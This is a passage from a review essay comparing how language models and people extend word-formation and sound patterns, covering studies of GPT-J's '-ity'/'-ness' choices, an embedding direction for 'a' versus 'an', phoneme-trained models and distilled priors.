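GPT-J's choices were closest to those of analogy trained on tokens, while people's were closest to those of analogy trained on types. The two versions of analogy give different predictions for the made-up adjective "pepulative". Of the nouns formed from known adjectives in "-lative", 88 end in "-ity" and 27 in "-ness", so training on types, which counts each word once, favors "pepulativity". But one of the closest known adjectives is "manipulative", and "manipulativeness" occurs 1,544 times in the training text, compared with 26 for "manipulativity". Training on tokens, which counts every occurrence,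 therefore shifts the prediction to "pepulativeness", which GPT-J also chooses. The rule learner chooses "pepulativity" with either kind of training because its best rule adds "-ity" after "-tive".

The advantage of analogy is modest. For "-ive", the rule learner trained on tokens was not significantly worse than the analogy learner at matching GPT-J. Even the best learner disagreed with GPT-J on about three adjectives in ten, compared with five for guessing. In the comparison with people, analogy beat rules by two adjectives out of 50 for "-ive" and four for "-ous". Scoring against the majority also does not measure how divided the speakers were on each word.

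Hofmann and colleagues then used real words to test whether GPT-J might apply a rule to the regular types and use analogy only for the rest. They took adjectives for which only one of the two nouns occurred in the training text, and measured how much more probable GPT-J made that noun than the other. They argued that if GPT-J formed nouns from "-ish" adjectives by rule, a noun's frequency should not affect this gap. The gap was larger for nouns that occurred more than 100 times than for those that occurred at most ten times, for all ten adjective types and with every prompt. The effect was smaller for more regular types, as analogy predicts, because all the similar words already support the same ending.

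They conclude that GPT-J handles none of these adjectives by rule, but the evidence shows only that it stores information about regular words from its training data. The weaker version of the rules-plus-memory account also allows regular words to be stored, so the frequency effect contradicts only the strict version.

The evidence that GPT-J depends on token frequency more than people do is stronger, because a separate test also supports it. People tend to find a rare word familiar if they recognise its parts, as with "precancellation". Among 2,835 rare English words, people rated those with recognisable parts as more familiar than the others, but GPT-J gave those words lower probabilities on average, in line with their slightly lower frequency. In a larger set of 19,320 words, frequency explained 75% of the variation in GPT-J's probabilities but only 37% of the variation in people's ratings.

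GPT-4 matched people's choices on the variable adjectives even less well than GPT-J, and did no better than chance. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that larger models may rely more on token frequency, but this is a guess, since it rests on two models that were tested in different ways. The speakers were mostly university-educated, while much of GPT-J's training text came from the web, so some of the mismatch could reflect different varieties of English.

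### A direction for "a" and "an"

Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, examined the model's internal workings instead of comparing its answers with those of simpler learners. They studied the choice between "a" and "an", which depends on the next sound, not the next letter. English speakers say "an hour" and "a university", although "hour" begins with a consonant letter and "university" with a vowel letter.

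A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its embedding. Kim and Lee looked for a weighted sum of these numbers that would separate tokens beginning with a vowel sound from those beginning with a consonant sound. The weights define a direction, and the sum measures how far a token lies along it. They found the weights using about 9,000 to 10,000 tokens whose spelling and sound agree, such as "apple" and "banana", and tested them only on exceptions such as "hour", "honor" and "unique".

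A rule based on the first letter would get every exception wrong. The direction classified all 41 exceptions correctly in Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters), 39 of 41 in Qwen2.5 (3 billion) and 49 of 50 in Gemma 3 (1 billion). Qwen's errors were "heir" and "honors". When Kim and Lee removed this direction from the embeddings and tried to find another, they did no better than chance, so the information seems to lie along a single direction.

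A pattern in the embeddings could be there without affecting the model's choices. To test this, Kim and Lee invented tokens that had no spelling at all. They generated 500 random embeddings with the same overall statistics as real ones, and set each one's position along the direction to a value of their choice:

new embedding = z − (z · d) d + α d

Here z is the random embedding, d is the direction (with length 1), z · d is the weighted sum, and α is the chosen position. For example, if z is (2, 1) and d is (0.6, 0.8), the weighted sum is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Subtracting 2 × d leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose weighted sum is zero. If α is 5, adding 5 × d gives (3.8, 3.4), whose weighted sum is 5. The part of the embedding unrelated to the direction stays the same.

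Kim and Lee put each invented token into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ___" and had the models translate it into English. Chinese doesn't distinguish "a" from "an", so the sentence gave no hint about which to use. When they set the token's position to the average for words beginning with a consonant sound, the models nearly always chose "a". As they moved it to the average for words beginning with a vowel sound, the models switched to "an" for most tokens. The preference for "an" was weaker than the preference for "a", perhaps because "a" is more common in English.

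These tokens can't have been in the training data, so the models had no memorised article for them. But the tokens also have no pronunciation, so people can't take the same test. The experiment also doesn't show how a model would handle a made-up word in ordinary spelling. If the first token of such a word were "un", the word could begin like "unhappy", which takes "an", or like "unicorn", which takes "a". Kim and Lee excluded tokens that often occur with both articles.

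It is also unclear whether the direction represents sound. Kim and Lee had no recordings or transcriptions, and labelled a token as beginning with a vowel sound if it followed "an" at least 95% of the time in Wikipedia. The direction might therefore represent "goes with 'an'", which a model could learn separately for "hour" and "honor" from the articles before them. The invented tokens show that the model uses this information in the same way for every word, but not that it used pronunciation to work out the right article for "hour".

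### Choosing the article before the noun

A language model writes from left to right, so it has to choose "a" or "an" before it produces the next word. Kim and Lee tested whether the model already has information about that word when it chooses the article. They trained a simple formula to predict the word after the article from the model's internal numbers just before the article. In the later layers of the three models they tested, the right word was among the formula's top five predictions up to about 90% of the time, far more often than for similar predictions at random places in the text.

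They then changed those internal numbers along the direction that would correspond to "a" and "an" at that earlier point. In the best layers, this switched the article in 84% to 90% of cases. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters gave similar results, with 82% for the guesses and 86% for the switches. Kim and Lee used only passages where the model's top predictions for the article and the next word both matched the text, so these figures apply to fairly predictable wording.

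The invented-token test also worked in four other languages, each with a different model:

| Language | Choice | Depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Korean | object ending "-eul" or "-reul" | whether the noun ends in a consonant |
| Turkish | "-de/-te" or "-da/-ta" ("in" or "at") | whether the noun's last vowel is front or back |
| Italian | "un" or "uno" ("a") | the sounds at the start of the next word |
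| French | "le/la" or "l'" ("the") | whether the next word begins with a vowel sound |

In each language, moving the invented token along the direction shifted the model's choice as expected. In French and Italian, where the article comes before the noun, the models also had information about the next word in advance. Changing that information along the direction switched the article in 75% of French cases and 66% of Italian ones. In Korean and Turkish, the noun comes first, so the model doesn't need to anticipate it.

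Kim and Lee also asked the three English models directly whether the invented noun began with a vowel sound or a consonant sound. Moving the token along the direction had only weak and inconsistent effects on the models' answers, even though the same change had determined which article they chose. Kim and Lee conclude that the information a model uses to choose a form is not reliably available when it answers questions about sound.

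That would be odd for a person, who can usually say that "hour" begins with a vowel sound. But a language model can learn which article goes with a word from millions of ordinary sentences, while it has to learn about pronunciation from dictionaries and other texts that describe it. If the direction represents only the choice of article, there is no reason for it to affect answers about sound. Yao's thesis shows that models can answer some questions about pronunciation, but those questions used written words, so the models could rely on letters, which the invented tokens didn't have.

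### Whether the two studies conflict

Hofmann and colleagues reject rules as the explanation for GPT-J's choices. Kim and Lee use "rule-like" to describe how the models behave when they generalise, and say that their experiments can't settle whether a model applies a rule internally. The choice between "a" and "an" is also almost completely regular when it is based on sound, so it resembles the adjectives in "-ish", for which rules and analogy made the same predictions.

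Kim and Lee's results do limit the kind of analogy a model could be using. The invented tokens were random except for their position along one direction, yet the choice between "a" and "an" depended mostly on that position. If the model had used every kind of resemblance to known words, the rest of the embedding would have affected the choice too. An analogy based only on resemblance along this direction could produce the same results, but it would be hard to distinguish from a rule for using "an" above a certain value.

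The two studies also examined different models and different patterns, so both could be right. A model might use one shared property to choose "a" or "an", where that property almost always gives the correct answer, but rely on similar words to choose "-ity" or "-ness", where no single property is that reliable.

Researchers could test this by applying each method to the other pattern. If a model's confidence in "an" is much higher before common words than before rare ones that begin with the same sound, its choice of article also depends on memory for individual words. If the embeddings have a direction for "-ity" and "-ness", moving a made-up adjective's embedding along it should change the ending. Researchers could then check whether the rest of the embedding, which records what the adjective resembles, still affects the choice.

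## Changing the input, the training data or the learner

Researchers have tried to make networks extend patterns as people do by changing the form in which the networks receive words, the words they train on, or the way they learn from them. The researchers have usually measured the results by counting correct answers. A higher score doesn't show that a model has become more like people, just as it didn't for the program that added "-ed" to every verb.

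### Phonemes instead of spelling

In *From Babble to Words*, Goriely, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2024) converted 100 million words of English text into phonemes and trained GPT-2, a small language model, on eight versions of the text. Each version used either spelling or phonemes, split the text into either chunks or single symbols, and either kept or removed the spaces between words, which speech doesn't have.

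They then gave the phoneme models pairs such as "temperature" and the made-up "tempfature" and counted how often a model gave the real word the higher probability. A second test used pairs of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

| Training text | Real word preferred (%) | Grammatical sentence preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling in chunks, with spaces | | 77.8 |
| Phonemes in chunks, with spaces | 67.3 | 74.7 |
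| Phonemes in chunks, no spaces | 71.2 | 71.7 |
| Single phonemes, with spaces | 89.6 | 74.7 |
| Single phonemes, no spaces | 87.8 | 72.5 |

Splitting the text into single phonemes raised the first score by 17 to 22 points. Writing the text in phonemes but leaving them grouped in chunks was not enough, because a chunk can hide the one or two sounds that distinguish the words in a pair. Each model was trained only once, so the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

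This test has a correct answer for every pair and doesn't measure which made-up words people find acceptable. But a researcher could give a phoneme model Berko's test in its original form by comparing the probabilities of "luns" with /z/ and "luns" with /s/ after "there are two", which is impossible with a model that reads spelling.

The phonemes came from a pronunciation program with a single American accent, so they lack the variation of real speech. They also lack prosody (rhythm and intonation). *Prosodic Structure as a Critical Component in Phonemic Language Modelling* (2026) reports gains from adding prosody, but the prosody was estimated from text, and again each model was trained only once.

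### Learning from recordings

Gašper Beguš went further and trained networks on recordings that were not divided into phonemes. He used generative adversarial networks, in which one network turns random numbers into sound and a second learns to distinguish that sound from real recordings. The first learns to make the two harder to tell apart. The network described earlier that extended reduplication to words beginning with /s/ was of this type.

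This is evidence that a network can extend a sound pattern without being given phonemes or sound properties. But it doesn't show that the network would produce forms that fit the pattern as often as speakers do. The basic design also takes random numbers as input instead of a word, so researchers can't simply enter "wug" and get its plural.

### Training on as much language as a child hears

Griffiths and colleagues cite estimates that people learn language from between 10 million and 100 million words, while large language models train on trillions. The BabyLM workshops challenge researchers to train models on the smaller amount, using data that includes some speech to children.

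Some phoneme models use far less training data. *IPA-CHILDES & G2P+* (2025) describes models of 11 languages, each trained on 500,000 words from recordings of children and the adults around them, and examines what the models learn about the properties of sounds. *BabyLM's First Words* (2025) covers 31 languages and removes the word boundaries from the training text, but the models still picked up information about where words begin and end. A child has to find words in speech before learning their plurals, whereas the past-tense networks received a list of separate verbs. Here too, the researchers compared the models with the correct boundaries, not with people's answers to made-up words.

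Training a model on less data doesn't necessarily make it more like people. Griffiths and colleagues note that language models become much less capable when they train on only as much text as a person encounters. The transformers that trained on only 100 words copied new stems badly.

The amount of input does affect people's answers, however. In a large wug test from 2015, non-native speakers of English gave fewer regular past tenses than native speakers. In *Learner dynamics in a model of wug inflection*, Frank, Smith and Cuskley use a model based on the frequency and sounds of verbs to explain this difference by how much English each group has encountered and how often different verbs occurred in it. A network trained on one fixed list can't reproduce such a difference, so researchers should match its training data to the speakers they compare it with.

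### Counting each word once

Most past-tense studies train on types, and in the test of "-ity" and "-ness", learners trained on types also matched people better than those trained on tokens. But repetition may matter more to people than researchers assume when they train on types.

Jarosz, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Type and Token Frequency Jointly Drive Learning of Morphology*, taught people invented languages in which they had to memorize each noun's plural ending. People extended an ending to new nouns more readily if more nouns took it, and also if they had heard those nouns more often. Repetition may help in a short experiment simply because people remember more of the nouns. It might matter less for a native language, since adults already know its common words well.

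A compromise is to count repetitions of a word but give each additional one less weight. In Corkery and colleagues' networks, this worked about as well for the English past tense as counting each word once, so the past tense gives little reason to prefer either method.

### Starting from better weights

A neural network usually starts with random weights. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; journal version 2025), McCoy and Griffiths instead looked for starting weights that would make simple patterns easier to learn.

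McCoy and Griffiths began with a program that generates artificial languages and favors those with short definitions. One such language contains AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on. In each of 25,000 practice rounds, they copied the network, trained the copy on a few strings from one language, and tested it on other strings from the same language. They then adjusted the original network's starting weights so that a new copy would learn that language better. After many rounds, those weights should suit simple languages in general. The researchers call this process distilling a prior, where a prior is the set of expectations a learner has before seeing the data.

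In tests on 56 new artificial languages, the network learned from about as few examples as a program that searches explicitly for rules, while an ordinary network needed about ten times as many. The rule-searching program took between one minute and seven days per language, and the network took at most two and a half minutes.

McCoy and Griffiths also trained networks on 8.5 million words that parents had said to their children. Perplexity, a measure of error in predicting the next word, was 19.67 with the special starting weights and 19.75 without them. For a small network trained on one thirty-second of the text, it was 51.2 with them and 57.4 without. The largest network benefited more from the starting weights when it trained on half of the text (22.7 against 23.4) than on all of it, but large networks benefited little when they trained on very small amounts. McCoy and Griffiths suggest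 that a larger network needs more English to readjust weights that were set for artificial languages. The starting weights also improved the largest network's handling of phrases nested several levels deep.

In *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (2026), Well, Tarshish and colleagues dispute that the network acquired a prior at all. A true prior keeps influencing the learner throughout training, while further training can overwrite starting weights. McCoy and Griffiths trained the network on each new language for only 6 to 15 passes when examples were few. Errors on new strings rose when Well and colleagues continued the training.

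They also tested a language in which some number of a's is followed by the same number of b's. A learner that had found this rule would correctly predict the end of a string of any length. After training on 1,000 strings with up to 16 a's, the network did so only for strings with up to 38 a's. With 100,000 training strings, it reached 45.

The network's failure on 39 a's followed by 39 b's shows that it learned something other than the rule. This doesn't make it less human, since people would also struggle to judge that string without counting. Neither study tests sound patterns, so we don't know whether better starting weights would bring a network closer to people on made-up verbs. Researchers could test this by distilling a preference for simple sound changes into the starting weights, training the network on English verbs, and scoring it on Albright and Hayes's test words.

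### Inferring rules from a few words

Ellis, Albright and colleagues (2022), in *Synthesizing theories of human language with Bayesian program induction*, don't use a neural network. Their program searches for a short set of rules and word stems that together produce every form in the data. They illustrate the kind of problem it solves with the Serbo-Croatian adjective for "clear". Here it is with three other adjectives, in ordinary spelling ("j" sounds like English "y"):

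| Meaning | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|
| green | zelen | zelena |
| rich | bogat | bogata |
| clear | jasan | jasna |
| tiny | sitan | sitna |

Suppose the program starts with the first two adjectives. The simplest explanation is that the feminine adds "-a" to the masculine. The third adjective is a counterexample, because this rule gives "jasana" instead of "jasna".

The program then looks for a small change that fixes the error. Deleting the "a" before the last consonant when an ending follows would also turn "bogata" into "bogta". The stem could instead be "jasn". The feminine still adds "-a", and a new rule inserts "a" between two consonants at the end of a word, which turns the masculine "jasn" into "jasan". The same rule turns "sitn" into "sitan", and it doesn't change "zelen" or "bogat" because they end in a single consonant. All eight forms are now correct.

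To see why the program prefers this to a list, suppose it gives a penalty of 1 for each stored letter and each part of a rule. (Its actual penalties are more complicated.) Listing all eight forms gives a total penalty of 42. With the rule, the four stems add 18, the ending adds 1, and the rule itself adds 4 (the inserted vowel, the consonant on each side and the end of the word), for a total of 23.

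Now add "čest" (frequent), whose feminine is "česta". The insertion rule wrongly gives "česat" for the masculine. There are two ways to fix this:

| Solution | Added cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Store "čest" and "česta" as exceptions | 9 | 32 |
| Store the stem "čest" and insert "a" only before sounds like "n" | 5 | 28 |

A learner that prefers the shortest description would choose the narrower rule. Ellis and colleagues' program has to choose it anyway, because it can't store whole words as exceptions.

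Under these rules, a made-up adjective with the feminine "fibna" must have the stem "fibn" and the masculine "fiban". But someone who hears only the masculine "fiban" can't tell whether the feminine is "fibna", like "jasna", or "fibana", like "bogata". The stem "fibn" is one letter shorter than "fiban", so this method of counting favors "fibna". It would favor "fibna" even if most known adjectives were like "bogat", whereas people who match frequencies would then mostly say "fibana".

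Ellis and colleagues tested their program on 70 textbook problems from 58 languages. Each problem had at most a few hundred words. The program found all the correct stems for 60% of the problems and most of the correct stems for 79%. When they removed the properties of sounds and the ability to describe patterns over any distance, the program could solve only the simplest problems.

The correct answers here are linguists' analyses, and the textbook authors chose words that show the patterns clearly. The program also receives each word's class, which a child would have to work out. It is therefore better at explaining a regular alternation than at predicting how often people will say "splung".

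Ellis and colleagues also gave the program words like those in the infant experiments, such as three-syllable words with an ABB pattern. After a few examples, the program, like the infants, distinguished new words that followed the pattern from words that broke it, giving higher probabilities to those that followed it. A version that couldn't represent whole syllables needed more examples to do this.

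### Short descriptions for neural networks

A network can also learn by seeking the shortest description, if training penalises its complexity as well as its errors:

total length = length of the network's description + length of the data when described using the network

Memorising a verb shortens the second part but lengthens the first. The ordinary penalty of −ln p counts only errors, so in a large network it does not favour a general pattern over thousands of separate memories. Well and colleagues cite experiments on artificial languages in which this penalty favoured incorrect solutions over correct ones, and argue that the fault lies in what networks are trained to do.

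For past tenses, a penalty on complexity might stop the network from giving "-ed" a probability close to 1 for nearly every made-up verb. But it might also make the network more regular than people, because a single rule is simpler than a set of graded ones. "Went" would still be worth storing if the training data includes every occurrence of the word, because the errors from getting it wrong would add up. The artificial-language experiments don't show which of the two effects on made-up verbs would be stronger.

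### Learning words and patterns together

Ellis and colleagues' program has no memory for exceptions, and Corkery and colleagues' networks used the same weights for exceptions and new verbs. Another kind of learner keeps general patterns and individual words separate but lets them compete. *Gradient Exceptionality in Maximum Entropy Grammar with Lexically Specific Constraints* (Moore-Cantwell and Pater, 2016) describes a model in which some constraints apply to all words and others to a single word. In this model, a pattern becomes gradually less productive as the number of exceptions rises, whereas Yang's principle predicts that it stops being productive at a threshold.

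Jarosz, in *Morphological Decomposition*, uses a similar learner to work out whether a word is stored whole or built from a stem and an ending. All its weights start at zero and change as it processes words one at a time. The toy language has eight stems and two endings, A and B. Each ending appears on four stems, and every word with an ending occurs 100 times. The two endings differ only in how often their stems occur alone, which is 50 times on average for stems that take A and about 188 for those that take B.

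The learner stored all four words with A as wholes, but built three of the four words with B from their parts. It also extended B to new stems more readily. The endings have the same type and token frequency, so neither count can explain the difference. It came from how familiar the stems were without the ending, which can't affect a network trained only on lists of past tenses.

Jarosz and colleagues compared people in the 2025 experiments on invented languages with two learners that process words one at a time and are based on different linguistic theories. Both learners predicted the general trends in how quickly people learned the plurals, how far they extended them to new nouns, and how repetition affected this. This comparison is closer to the evidence needed than a score on correct forms, though matching a trend is easier than matching the spread of answers for each word.

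### Do built-in assumptions concede the case for rules?

Someone who believes that people use rules could argue that these proposals give up the original claim for networks. Rumelhart and McClelland's network was interesting because it had no rules. If a network can learn like a person only after practice on languages defined by rules, its success depends mainly on those rules.

Griffiths and colleagues reply that rules can describe the problem a learner has to solve without being how the learner solves it. A network can start with a preference for patterns that have short definitions and still store everything as weights. McCoy and Griffiths don't claim that people acquire their expectations through this kind of practice. They propose testing claims about what is innate by giving networks different expectations and seeing which networks learn most like people.

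This reply works for starting weights, but not for Ellis and colleagues' program, which has rules by design. However, not all of the program's built-in assumptions have to be written by hand, because it can also infer which types of rule are common across languages. After doing this with 30 of the textbook problems, it solved an average of 31% more of each of the hardest problems, though a child doesn't have data from 30 languages to learn from.

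Accepting that people use some rules doesn't mean accepting the rules-plus-memory account. Albright and Hayes's learner consists entirely of rules, yet their results count against a single default rule that ignores how a word sounds. People may also learn in different ways. In *Effects of Frequency and Distribution on Learning Minority Defaults* (2023), Pertsova, Prickett and Chen taught people an invented language whose default ending applied to a minority of words. Those who could state a rule relied more on the sounds of the words, while the others tended to overuse the most frequent ending. The Albright and Hayes learner captured the minority default, while a sequence-to-sequence network had trouble when the endings were equally frequent. So the case for rules may be stronger for some speakers or tasks than for others.

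### Would a larger model make them unnecessary?

The opposite objection is that built-in assumptions only make up for a lack of data or computing power. McCoy and Griffiths's own results partly support this, since their starting weights barely improved a large network's predictions of ordinary text once it trained on all 8.5 million words. Griffiths and colleagues add that large language models can learn new tasks from a few examples in a prompt, an ability that once seemed to require explicit rules.

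But a model that needs trillions of words can't explain how a child learns from millions. It may reach the same answers in a way that the child can't. This doesn't matter to someone who only wants to predict people's answers, and a larger model could be the best choice for that.

The evidence so far gives little reason to expect that size alone will make models match people more closely. In the tests of endings and pronunciation, GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 were not significantly better than much weaker models at matching people. More text also adds little information about some patterns. English has only about 200 irregular verbs, and nearly all of them will appear in a model's training text long before it reaches a trillion words. After that, more text mostly repeats the same verbs, and how far the model extends their patterns to a made-up verb like "spling" depends on how it learns from them.
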